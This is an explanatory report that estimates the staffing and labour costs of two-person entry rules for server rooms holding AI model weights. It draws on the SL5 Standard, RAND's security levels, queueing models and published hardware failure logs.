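# Staffing and Operating Costs of Two-Person Entry Rules in AI Data Centers

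## What a two-person entry rule requires

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be in a given room unless a second authorized person is there too. Security manuals also call it two-person integrity, and armed forces have long applied it to nuclear weapons and secret code material. Since 2024, proposals for guarding the most capable AI models have extended the rule to data centers, the buildings full of servers on which companies train and run those models. The rule is meant to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network, because anyone who copies them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by some thirty governments, models whose weights stay private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and up to December 2025 nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights.

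Under a two-person entry rule, no one may be alone with the servers that hold a model's weights. A data center runs day and night and its machines break at all hours, so people have to go in and repair them. The question is how much money and time it takes to follow the rule.

### Who goes into a server room

Technicians go in most often. They replace failed GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), memory modules and power supplies, and they clean or swap the cables that connect thousands of servers into one cluster. Facilities engineers look after the power and cooling, so they go in when a coolant line leaks or a breaker trips. Guards go in to patrol. When a part is under warranty, or the local staff can't fix a fault, the manufacturer may send its own engineer, who may never have been in the building before.

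Many AI companies rent data center space and often pay the operator's technicians to do physical work on their equipment, a service called remote hands. Tenants can already buy considerable control over who enters their space. Lambda (2025), a GPU cloud company, offers a hard-walled private room or a locked cage with customer-controlled badge access, and the customer can add cameras and post its own guards. These measures determine who may enter, but not whether that person may be there alone.

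This report illustrates the costs with a hypothetical cluster, called the example site, which has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each. Its staff make two hands-on visits an hour, each lasting one hour, so on average two visits are under way at any moment. The visit rate is an assumption that can be tested against failure logs.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest current text of the rule. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. A system at that level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The standard is an overlay, meaning it takes controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls by the US standards agency NIST, and adds its own guidance beneath each.

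The entry rule is in control PE-2(3), "Restrict Unescorted Access". NIST's version requires only that people without the right clearance or authorization be escorted. The overlay adds the two-person requirement. Under the overlay, only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized individuals must be present at all times. Anyone else, including vendors and holders of the next clearance down, needs a continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, and the site logs everything they do.

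SenL-5 is the highest of five private clearance tiers modelled on government vetting. Candidates fill in a disclosure form based on the US government's, and the company interviews them and their references. It then rescreens them every 13 months and intensively monitors their work on sensitive systems. The tier is described as one for custodians of the weights, but a technician replacing power supplies overnight would need the same clearance or an escort who has it. The second person therefore can't be just anyone on shift.

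PE-2(3) applies to Red Zones, which are any spaces where a system may store or process protected information, built to a US government standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The rule therefore covers the rest of the protected network as well as the Weight Enclaves, which are more tightly isolated groups of machines inside the network with direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues allow the network to extend into remote offices, giving San Francisco as an example, and require every access point to be in a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule would apply even at researchers' desks.

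The phrase "present at all times" also needs interpretation, and the reading chosen affects costs. It more likely means that two people must be inside whenever anyone is than that two must be there at every hour, even when there is no work to do. The draft's overview treats two-person integrity as a condition of access, and the draft also calls for motion detectors inside Red Zones, which would make little sense if the zones were never empty.

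A visiting vendor engineer needs a SenL-5 escort. The engineer is not an authorized individual in the draft's sense, so the escort is the only one in the room, and the rule requires two. On a strict reading, one vendor visit therefore takes three people, the engineer and two authorized individuals, though the draft never gives that number. A site could also argue that an engineer with an approved visit counts as the second person, which would reduce the total to two.

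The overlay is voluntary. It is version 0.1, a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and expects to revise it significantly. It covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. Its accrediting authority is the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so a company employee would decide whether to require two people or three. The overlay lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. NIST (2026) included the overlay in its July workshop on AI data center security, which does not amount to adopting it. The agency's own draft guideline for these sites, SP 800-239, is a separate document. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the guideline treats security at a site with several tenants as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners,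 though its discussion of security measures focuses more on operators.

### RAND's security levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that describes what a company would need at each level. The levels are cumulative, and the physical measures become much stricter over the top three.

At level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, every path from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders often, perhaps hourly, and for unauthorized devices less often, perhaps monthly. One authorized technician may still work alone.

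Level 4 puts people and electronic systems on every access route, so that neither one person nor a pair can reach the protected machines unless someone else lets them in. The site records each entry on paper and electronically. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines, so technicians cannot consult a repair manual on a laptop there. RAND also bars third parties from the protected setup at this level, whereas the SL5 Standard admits vendors under escort. Under RAND's version, the company would have to do the manufacturer's repairs itself or first move the broken machine out of the protected area, with any necessary precautions.

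RAND introduces the two-person rule at level 5, under the heading "Supervised access for everyone". Even authorized staff may interact with the system only when other trusted, authorized people are with them. Multiple armed guards secure the area at all times. Security takes priority over availability, so staff may not break the rules to restore a failed system. RAND cautions that these lists are not a standard and that readers should use them only to calibrate measures against outcomes.

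Level 5 also requires more people in the room. RAND calls for close and frequent inspection, for instance weekly, of every device on the isolated network for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden hardware. If an inspection took five minutes per server (a guess, and perhaps a low one), the example site would need about 1,040 hours of inspection a week, or six people working at all times. That is three times the repair work. The site would need these inspections with or without a two-person rule, and inspectors already in a room could serve as the second person for a technician there.

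### The choices that set the cost

Two-person rules differ in what the second person has to do. Under a room-level rule, any two authorized people in the room satisfy the requirement, and each can do separate work. Under a task-level rule, the second person must watch the first one's work. The SL5 Standard's wording ("present") fits a room-level rule. RAND refers to supervision in its heading, which sounds closer to a task-level rule, but in the text it asks only that nobody act alone.

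Room-level and task-level rules can require different numbers of people once two repairs are under way at the same time, which is the average at the example site. If both technicians are in one room, a room-level rule requires no one else, because each technician is the other's second person. A task-level rule requires two watchers as well, unless the technicians take turns watching each other and get half as much done. The table counts the people in the room or rooms at a site that escorts only people who lack clearance and at one that applies the strict reading of the SL5 text, first at room level and then at task level.

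| Who has work to do | Escorts only | Room-level rule | Task-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cleared technicians, separate repairs, same room | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two cleared technicians, separate repairs, different rooms | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One vendor engineer | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two remote-hands technicians without clearance, one repair | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The last row matters to tenants. If the operator's technicians lack the AI company's clearance, two of them don't count as an authorized pair, and every routine repair requires an escort. The tenant can pay for their vetting, if the operator agrees, or keep its own cleared staff on site around the clock. Staffing one position for every hour of the year takes about five full-time employees, a multiple known as the relief factor.

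The cost also depends on whether the second person must be a technician. A guard costs less and is probably already nearby. The SL5 draft requires a response to an intrusion alarm within five minutes where protected material is out in the open, and within fifteen where it is locked in approved containers. Running servers can't be locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit seems more likely to apply. But a guard needs SenL-5 clearance to count towards the pair, and going in leaves a gap in security at the door. Under a task-level rule, the guard would also have to understand the repair well enough to notice something wrong, which takes training that guards don't ordinarily get.

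A person watching by camera would be cheaper still, because one watcher could cover several rooms, so a company trying to cut the cost of the rule would probably try this first. Neither text mentions the option. The SL5 Standard's "present" seems to exclude it, while RAND's "supervised" leaves a little more room for it.

The number of rooms also affects staffing. In a single large hall, two technicians are often in sight of each other. If the same servers are spread over ten locked rooms, the technicians rarely are, so most visits need an extra person even under the room-level rule. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether a Weight Enclave needs isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. A company that confined the rule to its weight-holding rooms (those whose machines store or process the protected weights) would cover less than the Red Zones do. During training,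 though, the weights are spread across the GPUs of the whole cluster, which at the example site could mean every server room. Some designs shrink the covered area but require more engineering.

Dual authorization sounds similar to two-person entry but costs much less. It requires two people to approve a command, such as one to copy the weights, and they can do so from different places in a few minutes. NIST treats "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization, so a company that reports two-person control over its weights may mean only that. The SL5 Standard also requires dual authorization.

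### Would companies adopt it?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any AI developer already keeps pairs in its server rooms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some developers as committed to securing weights against criminal groups and insiders, and others as having made no public security commitments. A company can secure its weights against those threats without a two-person rule. Google DeepMind's safety framework comes closer to such a rule, though indirectly. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it aligns its security levels broadly with RAND's and recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, while stressing that the whole field has to take this on. RAND's level 4 includes the approval rule for entry but not yet the rule against being alone. The SL5 Standard lists OpenAI's chief information security officer and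 Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, but being listed does not necessarily mean they endorse it.

Developers are starting from a low level of security. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) put no company at level 3. Both are outside judgements and more than a year old. More recently, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) noted that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

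The draft takes into account that cost could make the project fail. It calls for security that respects competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating, and it requests evidence that could justify changing the requirements. In her talk, Thiergart said that government-style compartmentalization would reduce AI companies' productivity too much and that US clearance procedures are too slow for the industry. The Task Force's answer is to preserve a company's option to have level 5 in force within six months of deciding to. That would delay much of the cost of paired entry, but not all of it, because a company can't recruit, vet and train a round-the-clock roster of cleared technicians in six months unless much of the vetting system already exists.

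Sceptics expect companies to reject the strictest measures. Some people who have worked in formal security programmes go further and predict that firms will adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. Their main examples are network isolation and supply-chain restrictions, but the prediction also fits paired entry fairly well. Each choice above has a cheap option, and a company could post a guard outside the door, point a camera at the racks and report that it has two-person integrity. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, shares part of this diagnosis, arguing that market forces alone won't deliver this level of security and proposing a national effort instead.

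If paired entry applies only to server rooms, it mainly burdens repair crews and their budgets and hardly affects researchers, whose speed companies protect most. Extending it to offices, as the literal Red Zone text would, removes that advantage. Adoption looks more likely at a few special sites than everywhere. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a similar view of its own level 5 design for sites that run trained models. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology, but it counts restricted physical access among the constraints that limit general use, and it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

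RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 Standard give no cost for the second person, and there is no well-known published dollar estimate of two-person entry at an AI site. The summary of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares common security standards with the needs of AI training sites, mentions the cost of lost computing time when operators respond to an incident, but not staffing costs. An estimate for the example site has to start with the number of cleared people needed to have two available at every hour of the year.

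## Staff needed to keep a pair on duty around the clock

Covering one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An employer pays a full-time worker for 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40), but some of those hours are leave. In an old worked example for its own managers, the Social Security Administration subtracts 68 hours of holidays, 75 of sick leave, about 156 of annual leave and about 5 of administrative leave, leaving 1,776.5. A technician cleared for a room that holds model weights also loses some time to training and rescreening, so 1,750 hours is a reasonable working figure. Dividing 8,760 by 1,750 gives a relief factor of about five employees for each post.

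Emergency call centers and jails plan their staffing in much the same way. APCO International's *Determine Net Available Work Hours (NAWH)*, a worksheet for emergency call centers, starts with an employee's contract hours and subtracts holidays, sickness, training and other absences. The staffing workbook from the National Institute of Corrections, a US agency that advises prisons and jails, has a formula for turning net hours into a relief factor.

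The number of employees needed to fill one post around the clock varies somewhat with the assumptions. Without any leave it would be 4.2, the 168 hours in a week divided by 40. If each shift overlaps the next by half an hour for handover, three shifts a day add an hour and a half of paid time, and the number rises to 5.3. Without the overlap, but with more generous leave that reduced each employee's hours worked to 1,600 per year, it would be 5.5.

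### The smallest pair

Keeping two people available at every hour means filling two posts, which takes about ten employees. This minimum is the same whether the site has one repair a night or five.

On paper, ten people are enough to keep a pair on duty around the clock, but the relief factor only accounts for absences the roster can plan for. Under a two-person rule, neither worker can enter the room while the other is at lunch. If each takes a separate half-hour break in an eight-hour shift, the site has no pair available for an hour, or 12.5% of the shift. Taking breaks together halves that time. Sickness is harder to plan for. According to Social Security Administration figures, a worker calls in sick for about 4% of scheduled hours, so one or both members of a pair would be missing on about 8% of shifts, or nearly 90 of the year's 1,095.

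The site can pay overtime, call someone in, or leave the repair until the next shift. If it can't accept any of those, it needs a third person on every shift, or about 15 employees in total. Whether a third person is worth having depends on what the room is used for. Lexipol, a company that writes policies for public safety agencies, similarly advises jails that some posts need a replacement during breaks and others don't. If a training run can move to a spare server (a working machine kept idle for the purpose), the repair can usually wait until a lunch break is over.

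Many data centers would have to hire to reach even the minimum. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, described a site with two to three people on each shift as having one of the larger staffs it had seen. That count probably covers only the people who run power and cooling, and a large AI cluster also has hardware technicians.

*Revealing the Myth of Single Person Continuous Shift Coverage*, an article in the trade magazine Mission Critical, argues that staffing facilities shifts in pairs pays for itself. A person alone on shift mostly keeps watch, because electrical switching and work at heights need two people, while a pair can do scheduled maintenance that the site would otherwise contract out. This is plausible where there is enough contracted work to bring in-house, which at the prices worked out below would have to be about $600,000 worth a year for each added post.

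### What a post costs

US wage statistics have no separate category for data center technicians. The closest is probably computer network support specialists, whose work includes testing and troubleshooting servers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists their mean pay in May 2025 as $81,870 a year, or $39.36 an hour.

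An employer also pays for benefits and payroll taxes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), a full-time worker in private industry cost $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026, including $36.97 in wages and $4.40 in paid leave. An annual salary already includes paid leave, so the multiplier to apply to it is the total cost divided by the sum of wages and leave, or 1.31. Dividing by wages alone would give 1.46 and count the leave twice. The 1.31 multiplier brings the technician's annual cost to about $107,000.

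Training and vetting add to the cost. No good public figure exists for either at an AI company, so this estimate assumes they cost $13,000 per person per year. That brings the total loaded cost to about $120,000 per person, or 1.47 times pay, and a post costs five times that, $600,000 a year. Each further $1,000 per person for training and vetting would add $5,000 to the cost of a post.

Pay is the most uncertain part of the estimate. The low case uses the average pay of computer user support specialists, $67,330, which comes to about $101,000 loaded. Payscale's *Average Early-Career Data Center Technician Hourly Pay* (2026) gives a lower figure, $29.65 an hour, but covers only people early in their careers. The high case uses job postings. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, found that postings for network technicians in data centers offered a median of $10 an hour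 more than postings for the same job elsewhere. Adding $10 an hour to the official mean gives about $147,000 loaded, which is probably somewhat too high because the official mean already includes people who work in data centers. A post therefore costs between $500,000 and $735,000 a year, with $600,000 as the central figure.

The official wage figures also leave out shift premiums. A 10% premium on evening and night work, which makes up two-thirds of the hours, would add about $27,000 to each post. Employers may well have to pay it, because Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings for IT staff supporting data centers were nearly 40 times as likely to mention night work as postings for similar jobs elsewhere.

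### Waiting for a pair under a task-level rule

One pair on duty is enough for a quiet site. The example site is busier, with two visits an hour that each last an hour. How many people it needs depends on how long a broken server can wait for staff to become free.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for this, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges. It's known as Erlang C:

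$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}} \qquad\qquad W = \frac{C}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

λ is the number of jobs arriving per hour, and μ is the number one crew can finish per hour. A crew is one technician at a site without the rule, and two people under a task-level rule. The workload a is λ divided by μ, the average number of crews at work. The number of crews on shift is c, and k runs from 0 to c − 1 in the sum. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. C is the probability that every crew is busy when a new job arrives, and W is the average wait for a crew in hours, including jobs that don't wait.

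At the example site, λ is 2 and μ is 1, so a is 2. With four technicians who work alone, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 = 6.33, and the other term is 16/24 × 4/2 = 1.33. C is 1.33/(6.33 + 1.33), or 17%, and W is 0.17/(4 − 2) = 0.087 hours, about five minutes.

| People on shift | Crews | Share of time each crew is busy | Average wait | Employees | Labor cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, working alone | 4 | 50% | 5 minutes | 20 | $2.4 million |
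| 4, in pairs | 2 | 100% | grows without limit | 20 | $2.4 million |
| 6, in pairs | 3 | 67% | 27 minutes | 30 | $3.6 million |
| 8, in pairs | 4 | 50% | 5 minutes | 40 | $4.8 million |

In the second row, the backlog keeps growing even though two pairs can do two jobs an hour and an average of two jobs an hour arrive. Jobs arrive at random, so a pair sometimes stands idle in a quiet hour, and that lost time can't be used to clear the jobs that pile up in a busy one. Four people who could comfortably handle the work when each worked alone can't run the site under a task-level rule.

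Restoring the five-minute wait takes eight people on shift rather than four, which means 20 more employees and $2.4 million more a year. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many servers a failure idles. Adding the fourth pair costs $1.2 million a year and saves about 21 minutes on each of 17,520 annual visits, or roughly 6,300 hours of server downtime. That is about $190 per server-hour, or $24 per GPU-hour. Cloud companies generally rent GPUs for a few dollars an hour, so three pairs and a 27-minute wait are the better choice if a failure idles only the broken server. The fourth pair is worth paying for if a failure stops a job running across thousands of servers. Failure logs can help a site determine which case is more common.

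The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any free crew can take any job, and that visit lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few long ones. If every visit lasted exactly an hour, waits would be roughly half as long, though two pairs would still never catch up. Waits are longer when jobs cluster, for instance after a power fault.

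Police departments have studied the same trade-off. In 1981 New York City's budget office asked two Columbia University researchers how many one-officer patrol cars would match the response of the city's two-officer cars. In *The Feasibility of One-Officer Patrol in New York City*, Green and Kolesar (1984) used a queueing model in which some calls needed several cars at once. They analyzed about 20,000 incidents from three precincts, then extended the result to the whole city. To keep the average delay to urgent calls at about three minutes, one-officer patrol needed about 35% more cars but about 32% fewer officers.

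Their result implies that moving from single officers to pairs takes about 48% more people, compared with 100% at the example site. The increase is smaller partly because many police calls needed two or more officers anyway, so pairing added no staff to those calls. Similarly, if lifting a full server out of its rack already takes two technicians, a task-level rule adds little to that job. The rule therefore costs less when such repairs make up a larger share of the work.

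Green and Kolesar also assumed that an officer handling a call alone took 20% longer than a pair, partly because a partner can do the paperwork. They based this on police officials' judgment, with some support from a San Diego study. It may not apply in a server room, where the second person under a task-level rule is supposed to be watching. If it does apply, a pair would finish a one-hour job in 50 minutes, and a job would wait 11 minutes instead of 27 with three pairs on duty, which would make the six-person shift much more attractive.

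Their adjustment for time off the road, however, would raise the staffing estimate. Patrol cars were unavailable for about 30% of a shift because of meals, fuel and errands, so the researchers multiplied the number of cars by 1.43. Technicians also take time to eat, fetch parts and write up repairs. If the example site's staff were unavailable for the same share of time, it would need 5.7 posts to have four people available and 11.4 to have eight, and the added cost of the task-level rule would rise from $2.4 million to $3.4 million. Technicians are probably unavailable for a smaller share of their time, since some of this work is part of the visit itself.

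The formula suits a site that schedules its people in fixed pairs. It is less reliable where the same pool of staff covers both one-person and two-person jobs. Green and Kolesar (1984), in *A Comparison of the Multiple Dispatch and M/M/c Priority Queueing Models*, tried several ways of adjusting the simple model for police calls that needed more than one car, and found none consistently reliable. A company with a mixed workload should probably simulate its own shifts.

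### Lone workers under a room-level rule

The cost of a room-level rule depends on how often somebody would otherwise be alone in a room.

When visits start at random and don't influence one another, the number of people in a room follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. The probability of finding exactly n people inside is

$$P(n) = \frac{a^n e^{-a}}{n!}$$

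where a is again the average number present and e is about 2.718. Suppose all of the example site's work falls in one hall, so a is 2. The hall is empty 13.5% of the time, holds one person 27.1% of the time, and holds two or more for the remaining 59.4%. Someone is inside 86.5% of the time, so a lone worker accounts for 27.1/86.5, or 31%, of the occupied time.

If the same work is spread evenly over eight locked rooms, each room holds an average of 0.25 people. Each room is empty 77.9% of the time and holds exactly one person 19.5% of the time, so when a room is occupied, it has a lone worker in it 88% of the time.

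There is a simple expression for how many extra people this takes. With m equal rooms, the average number of technicians who are alone somewhere at a given moment, each of whom needs a companion, is

$$a\,e^{-a/m}$$

For the example site, that comes to 0.27 with one room, 0.74 with two, 1.21 with four and 1.56 with eight. It approaches 2, the task-level figure of one companion for every repair, as the number of rooms grows. Dividing a site into many small protected rooms therefore removes most of the advantage of the looser rule.

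In the single hall, the companions cost almost nothing. Four people are on shift, and on average only two of them are busy. When one technician is alone in the hall, an idle colleague goes in too and can fix any other server that fails in the meantime. When two or more jobs are under way, the technicians already keep each other company, so the shift never needs a fifth person. The companions spend about 2,400 hours a year in this role. That time would be worth about $160,000 if the site had other uses for it, but otherwise it comes out of idle hours that the site pays for anyway.

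With eight rooms, companions work about 13,600 hours a year, and four people are no longer enough because they can keep only two rooms open at once. Six people can keep three open, and a job that comes up in one of those rooms doesn't have to wait because the companion there can start on it. Averaged over the ways jobs can fall among the rooms, the wait with six people on shift is about seven minutes. This estimate is approximate and ignores walking time between rooms. The wait is close to the five minutes at a site without the rule, and much shorter than the 27 minutes with the same six people under a task-level rule.

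Visits in the model are unplanned. A site can do better than 31% in a single hall by saving up routine repairs and sending two technicians in together, which delays some repairs but adds no labor. Other people with the right clearance can also serve as the second person. If RAND's weekly device inspections added an average of six people to a single hall, a technician would be alone there for less than 1% of occupied time.

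### Fewer or longer visits

The rate of two visits an hour and the one-hour visit length are both assumptions. Occupancy depends only on their product, so a two-hour visit every two hours puts as many people in the room as a one-hour visit every hour. The waiting-time model depends on the rate and length separately, because a queue behind long jobs clears more slowly.

For each workload, the table's second column gives the fewest technicians, each working alone, needed to keep the average wait at about five minutes or less. The third column gives the yearly cost of replacing each of them with a pair.

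| Average repairs under way | Technicians per shift, working alone | Added cost of a task-level rule | Lone share of occupied time, one hall | Lone share of occupied time, eight rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a one-hour visit every two hours) | 2 | $1.2 million | 77% | 97% |
| 1 (a one-hour visit every hour) | 3 | $1.8 million | 58% | 94% |
| 2 (the example site) | 4 | $2.4 million | 31% | 88% |
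| 4 (two visits an hour, two hours each) | 7 | $4.2 million | 7% | 77% |

A task-level rule costs more in total at a busier site, but less per visit if the extra work comes from more visits rather than longer ones. It adds about $270 per visit at a site with one visit every two hours, and about $140 at the busier example site. Longer visits undo much of that saving. The site in the last row makes as many visits as the example site, but its visits are longer and the rule adds about $240 to each.

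Under a room-level rule, two people on shift are enough to cover one hall, whatever the workload. Technicians at quiet sites are alone in the hall most of the time, but that share drops quickly as the site gets busier, and with four simultaneous repairs they are almost never alone. Only sites with one technician on duty have to add a post, which costs $600,000.

A second technician would also shorten repair delays. With a visit every two hours, a job waits an hour on average for a technician working alone, who is busy with another job half the time. Under a room-level rule, two technicians in the same hall could take separate jobs, which would cut the average wait to four minutes. A company already unhappy with its repair delays might hire the second technician without any security rule, in which case very little of the $600,000 would be a cost of the rule.

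### The labor bill for the example site

Without a two-person rule, the example site has four technicians on each shift and 20 on the payroll, at $2.4 million a year. The rule adds the following, calculated at the central figure of $120,000 per person, with the low and high pay cases in brackets.

| Rule and layout | People on shift | Average wait | Extra employees | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
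| Room-level, one hall | 4 | 5 minutes | 0 | about zero |
| Room-level, eight rooms | 6 | about 7 minutes | 10 | $1.2 million ($1.0–1.5 million) |
| Task-level, accepting a longer wait | 6 | 27 minutes | 10 | $1.2 million ($1.0–1.5 million) |
| Task-level, same wait as before | 8 | 5 minutes | 20 | $2.4 million ($2.0–2.9 million) |

The most expensive of these costs $24 a year for each of the site's 100,000 GPUs. Even if the pay assumptions are off by half, the labor costs little compared with the hardware. Hiring and keeping 20 more people who can pass the vetting and will work nights may be harder than paying them.

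These estimates assume that the site can send its own cleared technicians to every job, and that the second person is a technician rather than a cheaper guard. They leave out vendor visits and any extra supervisors.

It also assumes that a protected room needs two people only when someone has to be inside. An auditor could read the rule more literally, since Thiergart and colleagues wrote "at all times", and require a pair in each room day and night, even when nothing needs repair. One hall would then need two posts, which the four technicians already on shift can cover. Eight rooms would need 16 posts. Those pairs could do the repairs themselves, but the site would still need 80 employees instead of its current 20, adding $7.2 million a year.

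## Hardware failure logs: how often someone must enter, and what delay costs

The staffing estimates assume that technicians at the example site make two hands-on visits an hour. Failure logs provide only an indirect check on that assumption, because operators rarely publish how often a person went to a rack. They publish counts of errors, interrupted jobs or broken servers, which differ by orders of magnitude. An error is an entry in a machine's log, often about a fault that clears by itself. An interruption stops a training job, which then has to restart. Only some interruptions lead to a visit, in which a technician replaces or reseats a part.

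### What the logs count

Error logs give the highest counts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) analyzed 855 days of logs (January 2022 to May 2024) from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It counted 63,253 errors on 848 GPUs, even after merging identical messages that came from one GPU within five seconds of each other. About 39,000 of these were memory errors of a single type, and one GPU produced 99% of them. Most of the rest were failed memory accesses, which software bugs can cause, or faults that staff can clear by resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

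Log entries that point to physical trouble are much rarer. GPUs dropped off the server's internal bus 31 times, often because of a loose connection, and failed 35 times to replace a bad row of memory with a spare. If all 66 events had led to a visit, technicians would have entered about once per thousand errors.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days in late 2025 on a cluster of 63 servers with 504 of NVIDIA's recent B200 GPUs, where the Korean company Upstage trained a language model. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, recorded 17 failure events. Counting each failed server separately gives 21, and counting training runs that ended abnormally gives 23. The best-known older figure is from Meta's Llama 3 training run, described in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs.

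According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed in an average month over two years, and as many as 5% did in the worst case. Later papers, including *ReviveMoE* by Li, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026), repeat this as a range of 2 to 5% a month, but the 5% is a bad month rather than the top of the normal range. The Vela crashes came mainly from the board that holds the GPUs, and less often from the links between GPUs or from memory modules, all of which need someone at the rack to repair.

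The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the phone maker vivo's AI lab, gives a daily failure rate of 0.1% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, after a period of improvement. The rate probably refers to servers, in which case it comes to 3% a month. The example site uses the same monthly rate, so an average of 12.5 of its 12,500 servers fail each day.

Network links fail separately from servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites an Alibaba figure that 0.057% of the links between a server and its first switch fail each month, which implies that a link lasts about 146 years on average. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much more pessimistic calculation, in which a 100,000-GPU cluster loses its first job to a broken link in under half an hour. That calculation assumes, without measurement, that links last five years.

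The table scales each count to 100,000 GPUs, or to 12,500 servers where the operator counted servers. The Alibaba row assumes one link per GPU.

| Cluster | Size and period | What the operator counted | Count | Per day at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 848 GPUs, 855 days | GPU errors, with repeats merged | 63,253 | 8,700 |
| B200 cluster | 504 GPUs, 55 days | Failure events, or runs that ended abnormally | 17 or 23 | 61 to 83 |
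| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | Interruptions of one training run | 419 | 47 |
| vivo | Thousands of GPUs | Daily failures, after improvements | 0.1% a day | 12.5 |
| IBM Vela | Thousands of GPUs, two years | Servers that crashed | 2% a month, 5% at worst | 8, or 21 at worst |
| Alibaba | Not stated | Links from server to first switch | 0.057% a month | 2 |

The two visits an hour assumed for the example site come to 48 a day, almost exactly the Llama 3 interruption rate. That assumption would be right if someone went to the rack for every interruption.

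### How many failures need a visit

Most interruptions don't require someone to enter. The Llama 3 cluster had up to 2,048 servers. About 74 of them would have crashed in 54 days at IBM's average rate, and about 111 at the example site's rate of 3% a month. Those crashes would equal 18 to 26% of the cluster's 419 interruptions. The comparison mixes two companies and two generations of GPU, so the true share could easily be 15% or 40%.

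The B200 cluster's failure log suggests a similar range. Ten of its 17 failure events carried error codes for which the standard response is to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. The other seven involved unreachable servers, slow servers or similar problems, so at most about 40% needed an immediate visit. Resets don't always fix the fault, though. One server failed three times in six weeks, and another needed a new GPU after it stopped recognizing the old one.

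Hardware faults don't always need a technician either. The most common fault on IBM's cluster was a slowdown in the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, and a reset fixed at least 95% of those.

Repairing a broken server can take more than one visit. IBM's own staff replace memory modules in one visit. The vendor repairs most failed GPU boards, which takes two visits because someone has to remove the server and later put it back. If 60% of the example site's failures need vendor repair, 12.5 failures a day require 20 visits. Link failures at Alibaba's rate add two more, for a total of 22 visits a day. That is roughly one an hour, half the assumed rate.

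The logs leave out some work. Technicians also swap fans and power supplies on servers that keep running, replace switches, and clean the connectors of links that drop out and recover, a fault known as flapping. Borrill reproduces an industry projection in which optical modules flap about 33 times as often as they fail permanently. Under the projection's assumptions, a site of 100,000 GPUs with 500,000 optical modules would have 40 flaps a day. If half of them led to a cleaning, total visits would rise to 42 a day.

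Two visits an hour is therefore plausible for a busy site and probably too high for a settled one. At one visit an hour, the task-level rule would add about $1.8 million a year in labor instead of $2.4 million.

### Why training resumes before the repair

A training job usually restarts long before anyone touches the failed server. When a server stops responding, the cluster's software replaces it with a spare and resumes the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as spares.

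Lablup measured most of these steps. The B200 cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of the run, and an abnormal ending destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work. Reloading took a median of 31 minutes. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software retried by itself and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. Manual restarts took up to 53 hours when a failure came at night or on a weekend. Automatic retries succeeded in only four of 12 sequences, mostly because restarting couldn't fix the underlying software or network fault. A two-person rule at the server room door would not change any of these delays.

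The same is true of slow servers. One IBM job on 768 GPUs suddenly ran almost three times slower because a single server with a power fault had throttled its GPUs. The job recovered its speed once the team removed that server, which could then be repaired at any time.

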